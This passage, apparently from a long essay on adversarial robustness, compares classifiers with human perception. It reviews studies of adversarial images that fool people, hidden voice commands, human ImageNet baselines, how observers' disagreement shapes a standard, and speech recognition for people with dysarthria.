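Elsayed and colleagues gave each of ten image classifiers an extra first layer that blurs a picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. They then used a program to search for changes to pictures that made all ten mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. They hoped that a change that fooled ten different networks would also affect a system they couldn't inspect, such as human vision.

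Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps, eight times the usual ImageNet limit, so the changes were easy to see. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by ten patches of high-contrast noise, and chose between the two classes. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, and a small extra effect becomes measurable.

The comparison pictures had the same change turned upside down, which adds just as much distortion but has little effect on networks. People made more errors when the change was the right way up. A later report of the experiment gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase. The effect on networks was much larger. Two networks not used in the search got only 6% to 17% of the attacked pictures right, compared with 85% to 95% of those with the upside-down change.

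In a second test, both of the answers people could choose from were wrong. They might see an aeroplane, for example, altered to push the networks towards "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the program's target class more often than chance. Poor picture quality alone can't explain a preference for one wrong answer over the other.

In a talk about this work, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) shows a picture of a spider that about 70% of people called a snake after a brief look, and says that nobody would do so with more time. But more time may not remove the whole effect. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, and people got 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the comparison pictures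 wrong. That gap is about as large as the average gap after a brief look. The reason may simply be that a large change can cover the part of a picture that distinguishes a cat from a dog, while the same change upside down, as used in the comparison pictures, covers some other part.

### Choosing the more cat-like picture

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps per colour value, and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, a program had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. Participants chose which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Others did the same task with sheep and chairs, dogs and bottles, and elephants and clocks.

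The 389 people in that experiment made the same choice as the networks 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The range was the same in another experiment, with 396 people, which compared an attacked copy with one carrying the same change flipped left to right. A third experiment, with 389 people, compared a copy that looked more like its true class to the networks with one that looked less like it, and the effect was 3 to 5 points. The bias grew with the size of the change. In his talk, Elsayed reports a significant bias even at 2 steps, but adds that the effects are much smaller on people than on networks.

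These results don't count against the judgement version, because someone who finds one copy of a photograph slightly more truck-like can still see that it doesn't show a truck. They do bear on the strictest reading of the indistinguishability version, under which no number of trials may reveal a difference. Sen and colleagues' participants could barely see a change of 4 steps, but here even 2 steps affected people's choices.

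The results of such experiments depend heavily on the set-up. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues address part of that problem by including comparisons with flipped and oppositely directed changes, but they still ask people which copy is more like a cat, not what the picture shows.

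### Changes found with robust networks

The best evidence against the assumption that people are robust comes from attacks on adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked 119 people to sort pictures into nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect). Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards. A program had altered the pictures to change how either an ordinary ResNet-50 or an adversarially trained one classified them.

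Changes that fooled the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but changes of the same size that fooled a robust network had a very large effect. At the largest size in the main comparison, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had no measurable effect.

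This is probably because faint patterns no longer change a robust network's classification, so the program has to alter features closer to those people use, such as an outline, an eye or the texture of fur.

The results don't seem to depend on special pictures or brief viewing. The program reached its target 51% of the time with photographs of the same animals from another source, 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet, and 70% when it started from random noise. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. People were still somewhat harder to fool than networks. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second network with the same kind of training.

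These changes are larger than Gaziv and colleagues' term for them, "low-norm", might suggest. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, their Euclidean norm was at most 30. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance between two images is 388. A change of 30 spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values alters each one by about 20 steps out of 255. The usual ImageNet limit of 4 steps per colour value allows a norm of at most 6.1, about a fifth of Gaziv and colleagues' limit.

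The result is surprising because people cope well with *random* changes of this size. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise with a norm of 30 leaves people's categories stable, while a deliberately chosen change of the same norm usually doesn't. The difference between average and worst-case robustness therefore also appears in people. Measuring the range people tolerate with random noise or blur can't show that they withstand every change of the same size. Hu and colleagues' thresholds are still usable for frost and compression, but they don't cover an attacker who may choose any pattern.

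The same technique can also help people recognise images. *L-WISE* (2024) used robust networks to strengthen the features of the correct category, and people became significantly more accurate at recognising basic animal categories. Conventional adjustments to lighting and contrast did not help in this way. The result supports the idea that the networks find features people use, and it is hard to explain if the changes merely damage the picture.

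### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, deny that anyone has found an adversarial example for people in the sense that machine learning researchers use for networks. Their definition starts from an arbitrary picture x that the observer labels correctly and any other class t that the attacker chooses in advance. The changed picture x + d is a targeted adversarial example if

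f(x + d) = t and ‖d‖ ≤ ε, with ε very small.

Wichmann and Geirhos give the example of a photograph of bananas. Changing each colour value by at most 1% of its full range, or about 2.5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, made a ResNet-50 classify the photograph as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos think no such change could make a person see a crocodile, and call this the crocodile conjecture. They argue that people rely heavily on shape, and a tiny change can't move the outline of a banana very far. They admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether the conjecture is true.

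The definition excludes all known illusions, ambiguous pictures such as the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and pictures that are merely hard. People make mistakes on these, but an attacker can't cause such mistakes at will with a photograph of their choosing. Wichmann and Geirhos say they would change their minds if people were fooled in a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", with the picture in the centre of vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and no colour value altered by more than 1%.

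None of the experiments meets that standard.

| Experiment | Limit on the change | Classes | Viewing time | Effect on people | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 steps per colour value | Three pairs of similar things | 60–70 ms | 4 to 9 more errors per 100 pictures | Large change, brief look, similar classes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, side-by-side copies | 2 to 16 steps per colour value | Includes unlike pairs, such as cat and truck | No limit | 3 to 7 points above guessing | People only compare copies and needn't mislabel either |
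| Gaziv and colleagues | Euclidean norm of 30, or about 20 steps per value if spread evenly | Any of nine categories to any other | 200 ms | About 60% choose the target | Change too large |

Gaziv and colleagues come closest, since their method works from arbitrary photographs and towards chosen categories. But even with their most efficient network, the changes had to reach a Euclidean norm of about 9 before people chose the target category 10% of the time. A change of 1% per colour value has a norm of at most 3.9. Their data are therefore consistent with the crocodile conjecture but can't prove it, because the networks are imperfect models of human vision and a better model might produce smaller changes that work.

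The conjecture is relevant to only part of the human-tolerance definition, which also covers changes with larger norms. If it's true, people and ordinary networks respond very differently to small-norm changes, which is a good reason to use people as the standard for those changes. But Gaziv and colleagues have found a large family of bigger changes that people don't withstand.

### A theorem that covers people

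Zheng Dai and David Gifford's theorem in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* applies to any way of sorting pictures into classes, including a person's. It covers pictures of n by n pixels with h colour channels, and any class that contains at least one picture but no more than half of all possible pictures. For any c above 0, a fraction smaller than 2e^(−2c²) of the pictures in such a class keep their label under every change to at most 2 + c√h·n colour values.

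For a 224 by 224 colour picture and c = 2, the two quantities are

2 + 2 × √3 × 224 = 777.96, and 2e^(−8) = 0.00067.

So for all but about 0.07% of the pictures in the class, changing at most 777 of the 150,528 colour values (about 0.5%) is enough to move the picture out of the class.

A simple example shows where such a number comes from. Suppose every colour value is 0 or 1, and a class contains all pictures in which fewer than half the values are 1. In a random picture, the number of 1s averages 75,264, which is half the values, with a standard deviation of about 194. A picture with 75,070 ones is in the class, but changing 194 of its 0s to 1s takes it out. Very few pictures are more than four standard deviations, or 776 changes, from the border.

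The proof shows that no other class can do much better. Suppose a class has a core whose members stay in the class after any 777 changes. The class then contains everything within 777 changes of the core. A known result about such spaces implies that adding all those neighbours makes any core at least 1,490 times larger, as long as the enlarged set fills no more than half the space. So the core can be at most 1/1,490 of the class, the same 0.07%.

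To apply this to people, Dai and Gifford treat all the pictures that a person would give any label as one class, and assume that this class contains no more than half of all possible pictures. Under that assumption, changing 777 values can turn nearly every picture in the class into one that a person would not label.

This may not apply to any actual photograph, because photographs are such a minute share of the 256^150,528 possible pictures that every one ever taken could belong to the exempt 0.07%. Most of the pictures that people would call a panda are also not clean photographs. There are vastly more ways to cover a panda in heavy static than to leave it clear, so people can only just make out the panda in a typical picture of this class, and a small change can make it unrecognisable.

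The changes can also be easy to see. Each of the 777 values can change from one end of the scale to the other, which is enough to repaint 259 whole pixels and draw a line slightly longer than the picture is wide. Dai and Gifford draw a thin outline of a parachute over a photograph and over static, and people see a parachute in both. People are right to see one, because each picture now contains a drawing of a parachute.

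The reply about visibility is the weaker of the two, because the paper has a separate bound for the Euclidean norm. For pictures with 256 levels per colour value, a change with a norm of 7.0 is enough for the same 99.93% of the class. Spread evenly, that change is less than 5 steps per value.

### Attacked pictures that people also mislabel

This kind of problem turns up in ordinary robustness tests. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model that classified 73.71% of images correctly under attacks with a limit of 8/255, a record at the time. They also fitted curves to many training runs to predict accuracy with larger models and more data. The curves levelled off near 90%, and reaching that level would have taken about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips then available.

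To find out why 100% seemed out of reach, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an older general-purpose model, labelled the pictures. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model, because the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of something else. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

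Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test is 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the level at which their curves flatten. The match is suggestive at best, since it relies on three raters who all worked on the project and who didn't label those 7,371 pictures.

The attack also didn't cause every human error. The raters averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked pictures, which the paper reports as 25% below their accuracy on the untouched versions. They therefore got about 89% of the untouched pictures right if the paper means percentage points, or 85% if it means a proportion. Either way, at least three in ten of their errors would probably have happened without the attack, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and some are hard to recognise. On the other hand, the attacks were aimed at the model,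 and people would presumably do worse against changes designed to fool them.

Even so, a target of 100% on this test seems wrong. To reach it, a model would have to answer "horse" for pictures in which people no longer see a horse, so the test would reward excessive invariance. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid pictures, which raises their model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap between the two barely changes, from 16.8 percentage points to 17.0, so the correction doesn't bring the model closer to human performance.

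### When the person is fooled as well

Dropping a picture because people mislabel it assumes that the correct label has changed along with their judgement. Elsayed and colleagues ask whether they have fooled people or made a picture of something else. They could settle this by asking people who have unlimited time to look. When those people also give the new label, researchers need another way to determine the correct one.

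Suppose someone tampers with the video from a level crossing so that a person on the track looks like a bush, both to the detector and to anyone watching the screen. As with the Müller-Lyer lines, the detector's error doesn't count against its robustness under the judgement and correctness versions of the definition, and the matching version even requires it to report a bush. But the person is still on the track, and a safety engineer is unlikely to excuse the error just because a human guard would have made it too.

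An engineer can ask for more robustness than humans have, but only up to a point. If a real bush could produce exactly the same video, no program that sees only the video can be right in both cases. Gaziv and colleagues' pictures are less extreme. They are at a distance of 30 from the originals, while two photographs are typically 130 apart, so they may well contain enough information about the original animal for a machine to identify it. When a picture doesn't contain enough information, the machine needs another source, such as a pressure sensor or a radar. Elsayed and colleagues similarly conclude that if attacks can fool the brain, security researchers should perhaps concentrate on systems that stay safe even though some of their parts aren't robust.

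Whether a changed label counts as a failure therefore depends on what the system is supposed to report. A program that sorts drawings and edited photographs should describe the picture as it now looks, so if an edit has turned a horse into a dog, "dog" is the right answer. The detector at the crossing should report what is on the track, and human judgement of the video is only evidence of that.

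## Which people, tested under which conditions

All four versions of the human-tolerance definition need data from people, and the formulas treat those data as a fixed fact about each picture or recording. But the data can change depending on which people the experimenter chooses, how long they may look or listen, and what question they are asked. These choices can therefore change what the definition requires of the system.

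### Hidden voice commands

In 2016, Carlini and others described sounds that the speech recogniser Sphinx transcribed as commands, although people seemed to hear only noise. They asked listeners to write down what they heard, and reported that 0% understood the messages and that listeners "believed our audio was not speech".

To make such a sound, a program splits the text of a command into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. It finds the acoustic features most likely to make Sphinx recognize each phoneme, then adjusts a sound wave until it has those features. It also keeps every phoneme as short as possible, which distorts the sound further.

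Lepori and Firestone (2022) made new sounds with the same program but asked different questions in *Can You Hear Me Now?* They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments, and about 77% passed the checks on attention and sound quality. Participants always chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hear a clip forwards and backwards, and say which version contains English | 70.6% |
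| 2 | Hear one clip and say whether it contains English | 62.2% |
| 3 | Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase, such as "laughter is the best…" | 67.6% |
| 4 | The same, but with the two words hidden until the clip has played once | 67.8% |
| 5 | Choose the answer to a sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

In a separate test, listeners had to transcribe clips like these. They got 0.6% right after one hearing, and another group got none right with unlimited replays. For ordinary computer-generated speech, the figures were 97% and 99.1%. So people score roughly zero or well above chance on the same kind of clip, depending on the question they are asked.

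The first two experiments don't show that anyone understood a word. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and playing a clip backwards reverses this, so people may have noticed only the reversal. Choosing "medicine" over "milk" takes some understanding, but people may need to understand only one word, such as "laughter". Lepori and Firestone also used only the 20 of 54 phrases that people had found easiest to identify as speech.

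The sums are harder to solve from fragments. A listener who hears only "minus" can guess that the smaller answer is more likely, so Lepori and Firestone separately analysed the trials on which that strategy gives the wrong answer. People got 67.8% of those right. Someone who catches both numbers but misses "plus" or "minus" can usually rule out a random wrong answer, so Lepori and Firestone seem to overstate the difficulty when they say that mishearing even one word would make a sum nearly impossible to answer. Still, these listeners had to pick out at least two words from audio that was supposed to sound like noise.

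They didn't do so very often. If a listener either knows the answer or guesses, and knows it on a share q of the trials, then

share correct = q + (1 − q) / 2.

For 64.6% correct, q is about 0.29. On this simple model, people understood roughly three sums in ten, so "people can hear it" and "people can't hear it" are equally misleading summaries.

Which question to use depends on the claim. If an attacker claims that a command is undetectable, a forced choice is the right test, and these clips fail it. A voice assistant's owner is in a different position. Lepori and Firestone told participants that a robot had hidden English messages in the clips, whereas someone cooking dinner has had no such warning and no list of answers. For the matching version of the definition, the best guide to what the assistant should do is what an unwarned listener reports, which is probably no words at all. (For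 some attacks the question makes no difference. As Lepori and Firestone note, nobody will understand a command at ultrasonic frequencies.)

### Adversarial images and the choice of labels

Zhou and Firestone (2019) had already tried this approach with pictures in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Most of their participants guessed which label a machine had given a strange image, often an abstract pattern that a network had confidently labeled a bagel or a pinwheel. Across eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

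That figure is based on the number of people, not the number of answers, so it doesn't show near-universal agreement. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated from the same data how often people chose the machine's label.

| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: the machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
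| Patterns: the machine's first choice or its second | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: find the picture that matches a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: say which other digit the machine saw | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
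| Solid objects with a misleading surface texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant needed two matches to count as above chance, and half of those with exactly one match counted too. By this measure, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures.

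Dujmović and colleagues then changed the answer options. They showed people ten of the patterns, with four labels for each. When the three other labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels shared some visible feature with the picture, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time; guessing would give 25%. For example, the other labels for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network had chosen its labels from all 1,000 ImageNet categories with over 99% confidence.

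Both figures depend on the labels people were offered, since random labels are often easy and the researchers picked the competing labels by eye to be difficult. The two results suggest that people see a colour or a shape, which is enough to reject "roof" for a round golden blob but not to identify it as a bagel. Agreement also depended on the picture, ranging from well above chance to below it when Dujmović and colleagues used different pictures that the network gave the same labels. People did no better than guessing on coloured static that the team made with a standard attack.

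Zhou and Firestone don't claim that people spontaneously recognise such images. They distinguish looking *like* a thing from appearing to *be* that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An ordinary classifier can't make this distinction because it has to pick a label, and people can't express it in a forced-choice test either. So a system meant to match people on these pictures and the people who set the standard both need the option to answer that they see nothing in particular.

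### How the set-up moves a threshold

The number of answer options in a test affects the tolerance threshold, even if the options contain no clues to the answer. Suppose an engineer sets the limit at 75% correct for the invented listener from the section on speech, who understands half the words at −6 dB. If the listener has to repeat the words, the S-shaped curve reaches 75% at −3.8 dB. If the listener chooses between two words and guesses when unsure, the limit is −6 dB, because understanding half the words gives a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The second limit allows noise about 66% more powerful, although the listener hears equally well in both tests.

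The formula for q above corrects for guessing, but it can't correct for the help people get from reading the options or for tempting wrong options that mislead them.

Replaying a clip may also affect how well people do. In Lepori and Firestone's fourth experiment, people chose the right last word 69.8% of the time when they heard the clip once and 67.8% of the time over all trials. This small difference doesn't show that replaying is useless, because people decided when to replay and may have done so mostly with the harder clips.

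Viewing time also complicates the comparison. Hu and colleagues' car task allowed 200 milliseconds per picture, and other researchers have deliberately used brief viewing times to bring out human mistakes. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), people took a median of 26 seconds to label a photograph, and sometimes as long as 40 minutes. They were more accurate on the pictures they labelled quickly, because they spent the extra time on difficult ones. A machine that outperforms people given 200 milliseconds may still miss things that the same people would find in half a minute.

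Context helps, as one would expect given that listeners heard missing letters where coughs had replaced them. *The Korean Speech Recognition Sentences* reports that listeners understood more words in noise when the last word of the sentence was predictable. Practice can help too. Zhou and Firestone's participants got better at finding the picture that matched the machine's label over just eight trials with coloured static.

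### Training and the human score on ImageNet

For years, the usual figure for human performance on ImageNet came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports a test of two annotators, who could make five guesses per picture. The first had an error rate of 5.1% after practising on 500 pictures, and the second had 12.0% after practising on 100. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) then reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, the first published claim to have surpassed people on this test. GoogLeNet had already done better than the second annotator a year earlier, with an error rate of about 6.8%.

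Shankar and colleagues made a more careful comparison. Three of the five labellers first reviewed every answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 pictures, so that any correct answer would count. All five then trained for about two months on difficult distinctions, particularly between animals, and wrote a guide to 431 of the 1,000 categories. Each labelled 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, which four of the same researchers had built in 2019 by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.

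| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Most accurate labeller on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% |

The best model beat two of the five labellers on ImageNet and lost to three, so whether it was "better than people" depended on the person. On pictures of objects it lost to all five. The labellers struggled mostly with animals, and of the ten pictures that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Most people can't tell a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog. Under the correctness version, confusing the two would therefore count as an error if a dog-show judge set the standard, but not if ordinary viewers did.

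The labellers differed much less in robustness than in accuracy. None of their scores changed by more than one percentage point between the two collections, while the best model lost 5.9 points. All the labellers were co-authors with a great deal of practice, and Shankar and colleagues didn't test untrained people. They suggest that untrained people would be less accurate but might be just as robust, which would make robustness the more stable human standard. That is plausible but still needs testing.

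The models in that comparison are old. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed a later model that scored 96.3% on 20,000 of the same ImageNet photographs. Five experts dismissed 298 of its 676 apparent mistakes because the model was right, the picture was unclear or the original label was faulty. That raised the score to 97.9%, although reviewing only the mistakes can only raise a score. The experts judged about 40% of the remaining mistakes obvious to anyone who understands the categories. As with altered pictures, a model can be more accurate than people and still misclassify pictures that they get right.

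People's labels also differ because many pictures have several right answers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true of 33.3% of ImageNet's validation photographs, and that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. When a photograph shows several objects, people may disagree with ImageNet's label about which is the main one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly a third of such photographs, the official label isn't the object people are most likely to choose.

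### Language, hearing and colour vision

For speech, the reference listeners' first language matters a great deal. *Second Language Experience Facilitates Sentence Recognition in Temporally-Modulated Noise for Non-native Listeners* describes earlier studies in which non-native listeners did about as well as native listeners in quiet but much worse in noise. A requirement based on native listeners is therefore stricter, but testing both groups in a quiet room may not show the difference.

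In *How Noise and Language Proficiency Influence Speech Recognition by Individual Non-Native Listeners*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2014) tested sixty native Chinese speakers who had never lived in an English-speaking environment. They understood between 15% and 92% of the words in English sentences played in quiet. For each listener, the researchers found the noise level that halved this score. This level did not correlate with the score in quiet, so the listeners who knew the most English weren't necessarily the least affected by noise.

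An engineer who wants people to set the standard for recognising speech in noise has to decide whether a machine should match their accuracy in noise or their relative loss of accuracy between quiet and noise. A recogniser that gets 30% of words right in quiet and 28% in traffic loses little accuracy, but it is too inaccurate to be useful in either condition.

Under the indistinguishability version, a machine must ignore more differences if the reference person has poor colour vision or hearing loss. Roughly one man in twelve of northern European descent has difficulty telling some reds from some greens. If the reference is a man who can't distinguish a red patch from a green one, a classifier must ignore the difference too, which is a bad rule for one that has to read traffic lights. Similarly, a listener with hearing loss can't detect some added sounds that others hear, so a recogniser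 would have to withstand those sounds as well.

A less sensitive observer makes the indistinguishability version stricter but the correctness version more lenient. Someone with hearing loss, for example, usually misses more words in noise, and the correctness version lets the recogniser miss those words too. Averaging across people doesn't give a neutral standard under either version. For the indistinguishability version, it seems safest to use the most sensitive observers, so that the system only has to ignore what practically nobody can detect.

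### Ten observers who disagree

Suppose ten people look at a photograph of a vehicle under heavy frost, and seven say "car" while three say "van". The rule for combining their answers determines what the system must do. In the table, the first four rules apply to the correctness version and the last applies to the matching version.

| Rule | If it is a car | If it is a van |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Must answer "car" | No requirement |
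| Unanimity | No requirement | No requirement |
| Best observer, chosen in advance, who says "van" | No requirement | Must answer "van" |
| Best answer on each picture | Must answer "car" | Must answer "van" |
| Distribution of answers | 70% "car", 30% "van" | 70% "car", 30% "van" |

If the best human answer on each picture sets the standard, the system must be right whenever at least one person is. The 2014 ImageNet study calculated a score of this kind. On 204 pictures that both annotators labelled, the first got 11 wrong and the second got 24 wrong, but both were wrong on only five, or about 2.4%. The rule breaks down if observers may guess. When ten people who can see nothing choose at random between two labels, at least one will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024, so the system would have to identify vehicles in images of pure static. To avoid this, one has to choose the best observer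 by their record on *other* pictures.

A unanimity requirement also depends on the number of observers. If each person clicks the wrong button on 2% of clear pictures, ten people all agree on 0.98^10, or 82%, of them. A hundred people all agree on only 13%, and with enough observers the requirement covers almost no pictures. Requiring 95% agreement instead of 100% largely solves this. A majority verdict, by contrast, becomes more stable as the group grows.

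A majority can be wrong about a picture that one person has understood. When Vasudevan and colleagues' experts disagreed about a new mistake by a model, they discussed it before voting, and quite often a single panellist had spotted evidence that changed the outcome. The panel also decided that a plain yellow car was a taxi after recognising a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. This is a good way to establish the truth, but it measures what people can work out with time and a search engine rather than what they can see in an image obscured by frost.

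The majority rule is hard to defend as a safety requirement. Suppose the ten people are watching the level crossing, and seven see a bush where three see a person. If a person is there, the rule allows the detector to miss them. Near-unanimity is a better minimum, because missing a person whom practically every observer sees is inexcusable. But it is a poor target because it sets no requirement for disputed cases, where accidents seem more likely. For those cases, a well-trained observer chosen in advance sets a higher standard that at least one person has met.

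The distribution rule doesn't suit a safety requirement either, since a detector that follows it copies people's mistakes. A split in people's answers is still useful as a warning that the picture is difficult and the train should perhaps slow down. But the share of people who see a person isn't the probability that someone is there. If three in ten see a person, the probability could be far above 30%, for instance if those three have the best eyesight.

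The distribution is the best of these standards for a scientific model of perception. Under the majority rule, a seven-to-three split counts the same as a ten-to-nothing one, and requiring unanimity excludes the ambiguous pictures, on which rival theories are most likely to make different predictions. But ten observers are too few to estimate the distribution precisely. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and measuring a share near 70% to within five points takes around 320 people.

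Even when exactly 70% of answers are "car", the split can have several causes. Every observer might be unsure, saying "car" seven times in ten and "van" the other three, or seven in ten observers might always say "car" while the rest always say "van". The researcher can tell these apart only by showing each person the picture again. In the first case, a person's two answers match 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time, and in the second they always match. The photograph might also contain both a car and a van, with people disagreeing only about which to name.

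A model also needs a score that rewards it for getting the distribution right. Counting matches with individual people doesn't, because always answering "car" matches 70% of them, while answering "car" 70% of the time and "van" 30% of the time matches only 58%. (The human ceiling in the 2026 study of robust classifiers shows the same advantage for the majority's answer.) A better choice is the logarithmic penalty. If the model gives "car" a probability r, the penalty is

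−0.7 × log(r) − 0.3 × log(1 − r).

The penalty is lowest when r is 0.7. With natural logarithms, it is 0.61 there, compared with 1.39 for a model that is 99% sure of "car".

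## Tasks for which human perception is the wrong target

The human-tolerance argument rests on the premise that human judgement determines the right answer. Borji (2022) rejects that premise in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, arguing that a system should agree with the ground truth and that whether it also agrees with people is "irrelevant".

Borji writes g(x) for the true label of a picture. If a system f labels x correctly, a changed picture x′ is an adversarial example when

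g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

The definition sets no limit on the size of the change, so it covers rotation, blur and stickers as well as faint static. g may come from human experts or physical measurements, but not from the average person. Borji still wants engineers to study human vision, because its robustness can show which features to rely on, such as outlines. He expects a system that is reliably right to behave much like a person. The essay is a personal view without experiments, but its definition is exact enough to test on an example such as a road sign.

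### A speed limit that every driver misreads

Suppose a camera system correctly reads a 30 km/h sign. Someone then paints two strokes on the sign, and every passing driver takes it for an 80, although the legal limit on that road is still 30.

| Standard | What the system must now read |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | No requirement, because drivers can tell the two signs apart |
| Judgement | No requirement, because drivers' answer has changed |
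| Correctness | No requirement, because drivers are wrong |
| Matching | 80 |
| Borji, with the legal limit as the truth | 30 |
| Borji, with experts labelling the photograph | No requirement, because the label has changed |

The last two rows differ only in where g comes from. If experts label the photograph, Borji's definition requires no more than the human-tolerance definition does. If g comes from the law, the definition gives the answer a safety engineer wants, but g is then no longer a function of the picture. Like the detector at the level crossing, the car needs a second source of information, such as a map, or at least a way to treat an 80 limit outside a school as doubtful.

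Ground truth is a more helpful target if the sign is only faded. Drivers going past at speed may misread it, but a sharp photograph still contains enough detail to make out the 3. The correctness version accepts any reading from the system, while Borji's definition requires 30, which seems fair.

### Speech that most listeners can't understand

Speakers usually know what they said, even if nobody else could make it out. This matters for people with dysarthria, a weakness or poor coordination of the muscles used for speech.

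Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, collected at least 300 short phrases from each of 432 people with speech disorders. For each speaker, they took a recogniser trained on typical speech and trained it further on that person's recordings. The personalised recognisers had a word error rate of 4.6%, compared with 31% for recognisers built for typical speech. Their error rate was also lower than that of expert human transcribers, apparently by about nine percentage points. Tomanek and MacDonald (2021), in *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset*, explain that three speech professionals transcribed 30 recordings per speaker, and that the recognisers' advantage over them was larger for speakers with more severe disorders.

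The recognisers had an advantage because each had trained on some 270 or more recordings of the speaker's voice. A speaker's family might have done better than the professionals. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The researchers worked with a Czech teenager who has severe dysarthria and breathes through an opening in the windpipe. Whisper large-v3, a leading general recogniser, got no words right. The researchers fitted a smaller version of Whisper to about 27 hours of the teenager's speech, then tested it and twelve people on 25 recordings of one to three words each. They counted errors by letter instead of by word, and this rate can also exceed 1.

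| Listener | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Eight Czech speakers who didn't know the teenager (average) | 1.182 |
| Four of the teenager's assistants (average) | 0.708 |
| Fitted recogniser | 0.565 |
| Best of the four assistants | 0.423 |

The best assistant was one of the researchers, who had prepared the recordings and knew roughly what to expect. Assistants normally read lips and ask questions too, so a test on sound alone underrates them. Still, 0.565 is a poor score. *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for one Dutch speaker. Word error rates were above 70% for listeners and for three general recognisers. Fitted recognisers beat the listeners, but their error rates were still above 23%.

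The human-tolerance definition gives poor guidance for such a recogniser. If strangers are the reference, the correctness version requires almost nothing, because they understand very little of what the teenager says. A recogniser that works in a quiet room but fails when a kettle boils would still meet the requirement, even though the teenager could no longer use it. The matching version requires the recogniser to reproduce the strangers' wrong guesses. The judgement version can be even worse when it compares any two recordings. If listeners report "no idea" for both "I'm thirsty" and "my arm hurts", the recogniser must give the same output for both, because the listeners' report hasn't changed.

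The correctness version sets a useful requirement when the best assistant is the reference, but it doesn't cover words that the assistant misses.

### Scans and X-rays

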